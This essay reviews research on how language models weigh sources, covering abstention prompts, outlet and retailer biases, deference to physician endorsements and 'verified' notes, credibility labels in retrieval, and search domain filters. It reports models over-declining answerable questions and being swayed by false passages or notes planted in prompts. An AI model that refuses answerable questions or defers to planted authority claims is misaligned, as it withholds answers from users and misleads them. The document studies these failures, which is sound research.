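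Letting a model decline to answer also has large effects. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three OpenAI models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of test items. Telling them to abstain when support was lacking cut this to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then also declined about 10% of the questions they could have answered.

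The paper's additional test on TruthfulQA shows that a rate of zero can mean the model answered no questions. With no supporting text in the prompt, the same kind of instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on every question. The paper counts this as a success because the models had no evidence to cite. But TruthfulQA's questions have known answers, and a user who wanted one would not have received it.

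*AbstentionBench* (2025) used a system prompt that told models "don't provide a guess" when the evidence was insufficient. The prompt could increase abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, but it included several other instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the one about guessing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) has a cleaner design. Its prompts ask for an answer based on factual information in the model's own knowledge, and a second version adds permission to say "I don't know". Both versions make the same request for facts, so comparing them shows the effect of the permission.

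### Fewer answers or better answers

A prompt that makes a model decline more questions can raise its accuracy on the ones it attempts without improving its recall, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, provide figures for recent small models. They gave the models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. These are the results on one of their two problem sets, called FLD, with the last column calculated from the others:

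| Model | Right, no "Unknown" option | Right, with the option | Declined | Accuracy on those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.1% |

With the option, the figure in the last column rose for all three models, but that column doesn't show whether a model gave fewer right answers. GPT-5.4-nano rose from 61.9% to 75.8%, and its wrong answers fell from about 38 in 100 to 7, but it also lost more than half of its right answers.

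The models declined even some problems they could answer. When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline and repeated the problems the models had declined, the models got about 66% right, against 50% for guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had much the same effect. When asked why they had declined, the models nearly always answered that the problem was unsolvable. The format of the question therefore caused some of the abstentions, though tests on another family of models suggest that this happens less in larger models.

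The effect was much smaller on factual questions. With "Unknown" added to MMLU's four options, the three models declined to answer only 1.4% to 2.4% of the questions, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. On medical exam questions, they declined 0.6% to 2.5%, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points. An option to decline may have a larger effect when a model has to write its own answer, since multiple-choice questions already give it plausible answers to choose from.

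This affects how we should read the ChatGPT results from 2023. Weller and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT declined to answer, and exact match counts a refusal as an error. "Using *only* information that can be attributed to Wikipedia" is a stricter request than "according to Wikipedia", and it may have turned some guesses into refusals. If so, ChatGPT may have lost some right answers on TriviaQA, where its score fell by 1.2 points, but also replaced some wrong answers with harmless refusals.

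## How models treat named sources without being told to

A chatbot's input often names sources. Search results include web addresses, and users paste in articles or write things like "my doctor says". Models react to these names even without an instruction about sources. An instruction to use authoritative sources therefore adds to a model's existing preferences, and it may change little if the model already favors such sources.

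### The same story under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, measured these preferences in twelve models, most of them small. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same content in different words, attached an outlet's name to each, and asked the model to choose the story that better met journalistic standards. They repeated this for every pair of outlets and counted how often the model chose each outlet's story. If names made no difference, each outlet would be chosen about half the time.

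The larger models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4, clearly favoured some outlets, while the smallest had weaker preferences. Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets in much the same order, perhaps because they had learned from similar web text. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes a similar ranking by type of source, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals.

Some of the preferences are sensible. In a version with research papers, models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics but only 19% for computer vision. Others depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano chose stories from Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when they were labelled with that name, but 53% when they were labelled with the outlet's X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that dishonest sites could exploit this by imitating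 a trusted name.

Asking a model about its preferences doesn't reliably reveal them. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when researchers asked it to rank them, but gave more weight to large followings when it chose between stories.

The researchers then used real news from AllSides, a website that shows how left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets cover the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the names were shown. After a swap, models often chose articles from right-leaning outlets that carried the names of left-leaning or centrist ones, so the name often affected the choice more than the text did.

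### Whether the preferences match expert ratings

Favouring certain outlets would improve accuracy if those outlets were right more often. The experiments with identical stories can't test this, but other researchers have compared models' ratings of outlets with experts' ratings.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models label 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on criteria such as factual accuracy and openness about ownership. The models correctly labeled 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini mislabeled 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Reliable right-leaning sites were the most likely to be mislabeled.

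The models did almost as well without the homepage. With only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. These models had evidently learned the reputations of many sites in training, even though they can't trace individual facts back to those sites.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the models could rate most of the outlets tested. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information. Yang and Menczer also reported this pattern in an earlier set of eight models. A request for reputable sources may therefore work less well for small or local outlets that the model has little information about.

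These results suggest that models can usually recognise a notoriously bad source without help. Telling them to be stricter could make them reject more good sources as well as bad ones, though neither study tested this. An outlet's overall rating is also a weak guide to whether a single claim is true, since reliable and unreliable outlets both publish a mix of true and false claims.

### Ignoring a name and looking for a price

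In the AllSides experiment, Khan and colleagues also tried to remove the preference by telling the models "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and asking them to focus on the quality of the article. The instruction had little effect, and sometimes the models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even more.

An instruction worked much better in a shopping task, where a model had to choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to choose by price. Telling it to choose by delivery speed raised how often it chose the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%.

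Khan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the first prompt was an instruction to ignore a preference, while the second steered models toward something. Another possible explanation is that a price is a number in the prompt, so the model can compare sellers directly, whereas quality is a judgement that the outlet's name may already have influenced. The two tasks differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

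If the second explanation is right, "use the FDA page" should work better than "use reputable sources", because the model can find "FDA" in the text. With the vaguer request, the model still has to select which sources count as reputable, as it did without the request. Even with a clear criterion, models can choose wrongly. GPT-4.1-Nano missed the cheapest seller in three cases out of ten, although it was given all the prices.

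### Agents that choose a worse item

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran their own searches, whereas the news experiments gave models a few ready-made options. Twelve models, including current ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each search returned up to ten results.

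Real search results differ in quality, so the researchers compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, such as a size and a maximum price. They also rotated the order of the results, because models may favour items near the top. From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each website, with the average website at 0, and converted it into a preference score:

preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

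The score is how much more often a model is expected to choose a website's items than an average website's. The value ν accounts for ties, in which the model chooses both items or neither. For example, if β is 0.5 and ν is 2, the score is 0.12, so the model is expected to choose that website's items 12 percentage points more often than an average website's.

Every model preferred some websites and avoided others. All twelve favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

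The preference could lead to worse choices. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, a typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When both websites were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

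The items may have differed in ways that the requirements didn't cover, so Song and colleagues also swapped the website names and addresses and left the rest of the text unchanged. Every model in every domain chose the same item more often when it carried a preferred website's name. For products, the difference ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama-4-Maverick.

A model could learn such a preference from ordinary training. The researchers trained three smaller models to choose the better of two products, which came from one invented retailer 80% of the time. When two products were equally good, the models chose that retailer's product in 70% to 75% of pairs. They had apparently learned to treat the retailer's name as a sign of quality. This helps on average as long as the retailer's products are usually better, but it misleads the model when the other product is better.

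Agents also used the website to fill in missing information. When a user set a price limit but the listing gave no price, some agents justified choosing a preferred retailer by saying that it usually had low prices. The researchers tested three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements: adding the same acceptable price to both listings, a general prompt that "The tagged source URL has no relation whatsoever to the product's price," and a prompt that the less-favoured retailer usually sells cheaply. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred retailer's product, first without a remedy and then with each one.

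| Model | No remedy | Price added | General prompt | Other retailer called cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The general prompt had almost no effect, like the request not to favour any news outlet. The prompt that named a retailer worked on every model, but it replaced one assumption with another that might be false, and it requires the user to know which retailer the model avoids. These results are fairly good evidence that a specific statement about a source changes a model's choices more than a general request to be fair.

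### The cost of trusting an expert

The same tendency can make a model more accurate when the source is right and less accurate when it is wrong. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) measured both effects in eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, using exam questions in medicine, law and mathematics. After each question, the researchers added a line such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B", and varied the person's expertise and whether the suggested answer was right.

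Their clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model related to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It answered 54.3% of MedQA questions correctly without any endorsement. The table shows how endorsements changed that score, in percentage points.

| Person endorsing an answer | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
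| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's correct endorsement raised the model's accuracy to 92.4%, while an incorrect one cut it to 18.7% and also made the model more confident in its answers. A student's correct endorsement made the model less accurate than no endorsement. Perhaps the model treated a beginner's opinion as a reason to doubt the answer, or perhaps the extra line lowered its accuracy in some other way.

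Whether this deference helps overall depends on how often the physician is right. If that share is p, and the physician's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, then:

accuracy = p × 92.4% + (1 − p) × 18.7%

With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would score 85%, far above its own 54.3%. With one who is right 30% of the time, it would score 41%. It would break even with a physician who is right about 48% of the time, so a weak model gains a lot from a good source. A model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly would have much less to gain and more to lose.

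Mammen and colleagues report that reasoning models were about as easy to mislead as other models. But they took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without letting it write anything first, so the test doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

Researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They took correct answers written in the style of an expert or a beginner, with no job titles, and measured the difference in the models' internal activations between the two styles. When they subtracted this difference while a model read a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, the model's accuracy moved back toward normal. Models therefore seem to process an expert title and an expert writing style in partly the same way, so a confident, technical style may have some of the same effect even without a named source.

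### Notes that claim to be verified

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested larger and newer models on trivia questions with free-form answers. They added a note that named no one and read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

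In the five open models, the "verified" note changed the most answers and the tentative note changed the fewest, although both gave the same wrong answer. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers. The wording of the claim to authority therefore mattered, even though the models could not check it. Anyone can put the word "verified" on a web page. The models may have followed the notes partly because a note in the prompt can look like information the user wants them to use.

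Most of the models accepted a wrong answer more often when it was attributed to a source than when a user introduced it with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". Developers already train models to be less sycophantic toward users, and Kumar and Chopra wanted to know whether deferring to a source is the same fault.

They recorded the models' activations with and without each kind of note. The average difference gave one "direction", or pattern of activations, for source notes and another for user notes. They could then remove a direction while the model was answering:

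new activations = h − (h · v) × v

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product h · v measures how strongly the pattern is present, so subtracting that amount of v from h removes the pattern.

In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and with a wrong user by 16.8 points. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6 points. Two other models showed the same pattern, though in OLMo-3.1 the source direction also had a large effect on agreement with users. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, the researchers couldn't separate deference to sources from the model's general habits as an assistant.

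Training a model to resist pressure from users may therefore leave it just as likely to follow a false "verified" note. Removing the source direction also reduced wrong answers by roughly 20 to 31 points when the note appeared inside a retrieved document. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models could still learn from correct sources, an ability any practical remedy would have to preserve. Users of commercial chatbots can't use this method because they can't alter the model's activations.

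### Errors from a textbook, a teacher or a friend

People may also attribute a mistaken belief to a source without asking whether it is true, as when a student asks for study materials about something "my textbook says." *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with 2,685 false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor asked for reading on it and attributed it to a source such as a textbook, a teacher, a colleague, a friend or the internet.

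The models objected less often to an error from a textbook than to the same error from a friend. Most models also objected less often when the user asked for reading than when the user asked whether the statement was true. The models often didn't object to statements they could identify as false. Across all requests for reading, 65.3% of replies contained some objection, and many of these objections were indirect or came after praise.

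The researchers then showed real replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the statements' accuracy before and after reading. For English and German speakers, only replies that plainly called the statement false reliably changed their ratings in the right direction. Even after those replies, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect objections. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that mixed agreement with an indirect objection significantly changed ratings.

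Starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute" made objections more common, and in English some models then objected about as often as when asked directly whether the statement was true. It also led to some objections to true statements. The phrase doesn't mention sources, so a model can become more critical of a textbook's error without being told which sources to trust.

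## Telling a model to weigh documents by credibility

Telling a model to favor credible sources is most likely to improve accuracy when the documents are already in the prompt and each one shows its source or a credibility label. The model then only has to give the more credible documents more weight, without searching or remembering where its training data came from. Researchers usually test this by putting a false document among true ones and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

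### Perfect scores in the prompt

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, the model received four relevant Wikipedia passages and one false passage, a news-style text that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. In one version, the prompt also stated a credibility score for every passage, 10 for those from Wikipedia and 1 for the false one. This made the task about as easy as it can be, because the model could ignore the passage scored 1 and still have all four relevant ones.

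The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answers. In the last row, the researchers used the same scores to directly reduce the model's attention to the false passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 50.4 | 20.6 | 55.7 |
| Four true | 28.9 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
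| Four true, one false | 11.9 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| Same, with scores stated | 12.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 | 53.5 |
| Same, with attention reduced | 33.6 | 59.9 | 36.9 | 64.4 |

A single false passage lowered both Llama models' scores well below what they got with no passages. Stating the credibility scores barely helped Llama2-13B on Natural Questions and made it worse on TriviaQA. Qwen1.5-7B gained only about 2 points on each dataset. Llama3-8B recovered 13.9 of the 17.1 points it had lost on Natural Questions and 16.7 of the 27.5 on TriviaQA, but it would still have done slightly better on TriviaQA with no documents.

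Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, ran a similar test with questions that require facts from several documents. These are their exact-match results on HotpotQA:

| Model | No false document | One false document | Same, with perfect scores | Same, with scores from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 43.9 | 20.1 | 43.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 49.9 | 19.3 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 18.5 | 45.1 | 35.1 |

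Here a prompt with perfect credibility scores undid nearly all the damage from the false document. But Mistral-7B did better with both a false document and scores than with neither, so cancelling out the false document can't explain the whole gain. The prompt with scores may also have led the model to write shorter answers, which match a reference answer more easily. A run with scores but no false document would show how much of the gain came from the prompt's format.

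Labels also made an early version of ChatGPT more accurate when some of the documents were fake news. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, used 480 four-option multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. They mixed real articles with fake ones that language models had written to support a wrong option, and marked each document's credibility as high, medium or low. Labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 34.0% to 60.4% when half of the documents were fake, and from 23.1% to 40.8% when three-quarters were fake. LLaMA-2-7B stayed close to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

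Pan and colleagues describe ChatGPT as having "limited sensitivity" to credibility, which seems too harsh for a gain of 26 points. Their prompt was also vague, with an instruction to combine the passages and their credibility but no explanation of what to do with a passage of low credibility. A longer prompt included instructions to analyse each document's content and credibility and to emphasise information that agreed with credible documents. When three-quarters of the documents were fake, this prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 40.8% to 45.0% and that of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 27.9% to 39.2%.

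Putting the most relevant documents first, without labels, also raised ChatGPT's score, to 42.7% with the same level of fake documents.

### Making a model act on the label

Llama2-13B followed the false passage even when its prompt included perfect credibility scores. To test whether the scores were the problem, Deng and colleagues applied the same scores inside the model.

When a language model processes a token, it draws information from earlier tokens. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much it draws from each. The model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called attention heads, of which Llama3-8B has 1,024. The method multiplies each weight by the document's rescaled score, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1:

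rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

new weight = old weight × rescaled score / total of all such products

If the true passages score 10 and the false one scores 1, rescaling changes these scores to 1 and 0. The question always has a rescaled score of 1. A head that gave 40% of its attention to the false passage now gives it none and spreads all of its attention over the rest of the prompt.

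When this change was made in every head, Llama3-8B scored 22.4 on Natural Questions, below the 29.9 it reached when the prompt stated the credibility scores. So the researchers tested each head separately on 100 sample questions, measuring how much the change reduced the probability of the wrong answer. They then changed only the heads with the largest effects, using another 100 questions to decide how many to include.

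With those heads, Llama2-13B rose from 12.5 to 33.6 on Natural Questions. The prompt and the attention method used the same scores, so the information was good enough and the model had failed to act on it. (The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompt had no sample questions to tune on.)

Even with false passages included, the attention method was sometimes more accurate than giving the model only the four true passages. Deng and colleagues suspect that some false passages revealed the right answer by naming it as wrong, as in a claim that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not to Roentgen.

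The attention method can do better or worse than a prompt, depending on the question set. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B perfect credibility scores, the attention method scored 50.8 on HotpotQA and the prompt scored 48.4. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-document questions, the attention method scored 20.0 and the prompt scored 30.7. Users of commercial chatbots also can't apply the method, just as they can't edit a model's activations.

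Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels. Pan and colleagues built about 15,000 training examples in which each document had a high, medium or low label. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. The researchers then trained models to produce such explanations.

This training improved LLaMA-2-7B's score on fake news, but nearly all of the gain seems to come from practice at answering questions from documents. With half of the news documents fake, the model scored 25.4% with labels before the training and 47.3% after it. A copy trained on the same questions without labels or explanations scored 46.3% on prompts that contained no labels. A trained version of Mistral-7B scored higher, at 67.9%, but it has no such control.

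Training with labels had a clearer benefit on HotpotQA, where the trained model scored 50.9% and the control 32.4%. However, the labels in that test showed how relevant a document was to the question, not how reliable its source was.

### When the labels are wrong

In ordinary use, nobody gives a chatbot perfect credibility scores for documents, so a model told to "prefer reputable sources" has to judge how credible each source is as well as act on that judgment.

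Deng and colleagues came closer to this situation by having GPT-3.5 score every passage for credibility. When Llama3-8B was told these scores, it got 24.2 on Natural Questions and 49.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 29.9 and 53.5 with perfect scores. In the HotpotQA test, replacing perfect scores with a model's own lowered Llama3-8B's result by about 10 points, though it still did twice as well as with no scores.

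More elaborate systems have the same weakness. The system that Jiang and colleagues built splits documents into short statements, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934", so that it can keep the true parts of an unreliable document. A language model rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10, and the system combines this with the statement's relevance to the question:

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

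A value of 0.4 for α worked best. The system then links the most reliable statements into chains of evidence and answers from those. On HotpotQA, the system reached 53.4 with perfect credibility scores and 40.3 with scores assigned by a model, while the simple prompt reached 48.4 and 38.5, so better credibility scores would have helped more than the better system did. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system's lead over the prompt was much larger with perfect credibility scores, at 45.4 to 30.7, but the system also lost about 15 points there when a model assigned them.

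The two requirements, a correct label and a model that acts on it, can be put into a simple formula:

change in accuracy = a × (q × G − (1 − q) × H)

Here q is the share of questions for which the labels are right, G is the gain from following a right label, and H is the harm from following a wrong one. The factor a runs from 0, for a model that ignores labels, to 1, for a model that follows them completely.

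In an invented example, G and H are both 30 points and a is 0.5. If the labels are right for 90% of questions, accuracy rises by 0.5 × (27 − 3) = 12 points. If they are right for only 60%, it rises by 3 points. If they are right for 40%, it falls by 3 points, and it would fall further for a model that follows instructions better. Mammen and colleagues found nearly equal values of G and H for a physician's endorsement.

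"Right" also depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Pan and colleagues rated relevance (R) and source reliability (S) from 1 to 3 and marked down old articles:

credibility = the lower of S and max(R − floor(age / threshold), 1)

If the threshold is one month, a highly relevant five-week-old article from a reliable site gets the lower of 3 and 2, which is medium. An old but accurate article can therefore get a low label. Penalizing age makes sense for news, but much less for facts that don't change, such as the boiling point of water.

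To test how much a model could gain from better labels, the same researchers replaced labels from a search program with labels that marked exactly the documents containing the evidence. On MuSiQue, a set of especially hard multi-document questions, their trained 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. Such labels practically point to the answer, though, which a source's reputation can't do. More detailed labels didn't help untrained models, whose accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons when the labels had ten levels instead of three.

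### Credibility against repetition

A score of 1 out of 10 is a much more explicit signal of credibility than anything in real search results, which show the source's name. *Whose Facts Win?* describes experiments that used source names instead of scores. The researchers invented both the facts and the sources so that no model could recall the answer or have learned an outlet's reputation.

Researchers gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about the same fictional subject, such as a person, building or event. The tables differed in only one value. For example, one table could list Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between the two dates. Each table's heading named its source, such as "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a social media account with a random name.

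The researchers measured how far the sources changed the choice:

preference = P(answer A, with sources shown) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when answer A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 points. The researchers showed the model each of 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders and averaged the preference across them.

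All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available". Eleven favored government agencies and newspapers over named people and social media users. All 13 favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't simply favoring larger numbers. Because the facts are invented, neither answer is right, so these results show what sways a model but not whether it becomes more accurate.

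The ranking was fragile. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. They measured how far each presentation shifted the models' preference, compared with showing the claim once, from one account.

| Social media claim | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| One table naming two accounts | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 |

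All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice, whether the copies came from one account or two. Adding the second account had very little effect beyond that of the second copy. When two accounts were named above a single table, the models still preferred the government. The models were therefore responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. This matters for web search, where many sites copy claims from one another.

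The researchers then added an instruction, much like the ones in the consumer guides, to "identify which sources support each option", assess their credibility before deciding, and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This moved the models back toward the government table, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking. Size alone can't explain this, because the instruction wasn't enough for a Qwen model with 72 billion. Without the sentence about repetition, the instruction worked slightly less well.

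Training had a larger effect. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy of it with this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(original, copy; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy's answers close to the original model's when nothing repeats. The second penalises the copy if a repeated table changes its answer.

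The training examples included only newspapers and named people, but the tests used government agencies and social media accounts. With this training and a prompt to assess credibility, repeating a table with no source moved the model's preference by 9.6 points, down from 45.9. The model also kept 21.5 of its original 29.6-point preference for the government table. Repeating a social media table moved it by 7.2 points, down from 33.2.

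This makes the model more consistent, which is useful only if its original preferences were sensible. Repetition can also be good evidence. If three hospitals independently publish the same dose, a model should give their agreement weight, and training against repetition might also reduce that weight.

### Answering from one kind of source

Some instructions go further and tell the model to use one kind of source and ignore everything else. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. Before each question they placed short claims, some right and some wrong, such as "The answer is bank, documents say" or "The answer is bank, I assume".

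A statistical model estimated how much a correct answer from each source (documents, the user or the language model's own knowledge) raised the odds that the language model would answer correctly. The language model's reliance on a source is that source's share of the total. In 39 of 54 combinations of language model and question set, the language models relied more on documents than on the user.

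The researchers then instructed Qwen3-8B to use a single source, such as "Base your answer ONLY on the information provided in the document statement." Each instruction increased reliance on the source it named, but compliance was far from complete. Telling the model to use only its own knowledge and completely ignore everyone else raised its reliance on that knowledge from 45.6% to 60.0%.

Li and colleagues also measured resistance, the share of questions on which the model kept its own correct answer after reading a wrong claim. Without an instruction, resistance was 45.3%. Telling the model to rely only on the user lowered it to 33.2%, and telling it to rely only on the document also lowered it. These drops are partly due to compliance, since a model that follows such an instruction repeats its source's mistakes. Telling the model to use only its own knowledge raised resistance to 56.5%,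 but it still gave up more than four in ten of its correct answers when a claim contradicted them.

The order of the claims also affected how much the models relied on documents. On the common-sense questions, median reliance across all 27 models was 21.7% when the document's claim came before the user's and 35.8% when it came after, right before the question. A user who asks a chatbot to search can't control the order in which the results enter the prompt.

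After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of right and wrong claims, its accuracy when shown wrong claims rose from 10.7% to 51.7%, but its accuracy when shown right ones fell from 96.7% to 89.6%. When the model's own answer was wrong and an outside claim was right, it accepted the correction 65% of the time, down from 92%. The training had made it better at telling good claims from bad ones, but also more sceptical of claims in general.

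### Models that reason first

A model that writes out its reasoning could, in principle, compare the sources before it answers. The instruction tests on Qwen3-8B included a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning, and the figures above for reliance and resistance come from that mode. But the researchers added the instruction only after the model had finished reasoning, when they asked for the final letter, so the model couldn't consider the instruction while reasoning. Without an instruction, Qwen3 models relied on documents over users somewhat more when they reasoned than when they didn't.

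The other tests have similar limits. *Whose Facts Win?* took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to two letters, with no reasoning beforehand. Pan and colleagues' longer prompt did ask the model to analyze each document, and it usually helped with fake news, but it also changed what the model was told to do.

None of these experiments tested a source instruction on a frontier reasoning model. I expect such a model to follow labels better, since Llama3-8B used stated scores far better than the older and larger Llama2-13B did. But a model that follows labels closely also follows bad ones. Kumar and Chopra found that GPT-5.4 often gave up correct answers because of a note that merely called its source "verified".

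## Systems that restrict what can be retrieved

In source-restricted retrieval, software limits which websites or documents a search can return, and the model can't override the limit. Developers can use it when they don't want to depend on the model's judgement of its sources. For example, if a user writes "prefer the FDA", the model can still open a forum post, but if the software permits only fda.gov, the post never enters the prompt.

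### Where a filter acts

OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, has an example of each approach, both about the drug semaglutide. In one, the prompt includes an instruction to "Prioritize reliable, up-to-date sources" such as peer-reviewed research and health organizations. In the other, code restricts the search to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and the websites of the World Health Organization, the CDC and the FDA.

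Suppose a developer uses the second approach for the paracetamol question and permits only fda.gov. The filter affects only which pages the search service can rank and return. The model still decides whether to search, what to search for and how to use the results.

The filter has no effect if the model answers from memory, as Claude may for a standard drug dose. According to Anthropic, developers can make Claude search more readily through the system prompt (their standing instructions), and OpenAI offers some models that always search before they respond. But the search tool must already be on. OpenAI's *web search*, a separate guide for people building agents, notes that asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn the tool on.

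A filter can be an allowlist, which names the only sites a search may return, or a blocklist, which names sites it may not return. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains in either. Anthropic accepts either in a request, but not both, and an organization's administrators can also restrict domains. TanStack, which makes software that connects to Perplexity's search service, gives Perplexity's limit as 20 entries. Because the web has many millions of sites, a blocklist of 100 removes only a few known bad sites, while an allowlist of 100 excludes nearly the whole web, including good sites that the developer didn't think of.

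An allowlist also generally applies to whole sites. PubMed lists small preliminary studies next to large trials, so restricting a search to PubMed doesn't remove weak evidence. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, developers can limit an entry to one part of a site, such as "docs.example.com", and search filters also accept a path, such as "example.com/blog". But Anthropic's tool for opening a page by its address checks only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches anything there. If a developer used the same list for both tools, Claude could find pages under "example.com/blog" but not open them.

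Filters may also fail. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that blocked sites still appeared in 13 of 213 cases. Another participant suggested that the service might apply the filter after the search or fail to match some site names. It's unclear from one report how common the problem is, but developers can check for it themselves because OpenAI's tool can list every page the model consulted, often more than it cites.

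### When a restriction helps

Restricting a search makes it less likely that the model reads a bad page, but more likely that the search finds nothing useful. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

accuracy = c × s × r + (1 − c) × m

Here c, the coverage, is the chance that the search finds a relevant passage, s is the chance that this passage is right, and r is the chance that the model reads it correctly. When the search finds nothing, the model answers from memory with accuracy m.

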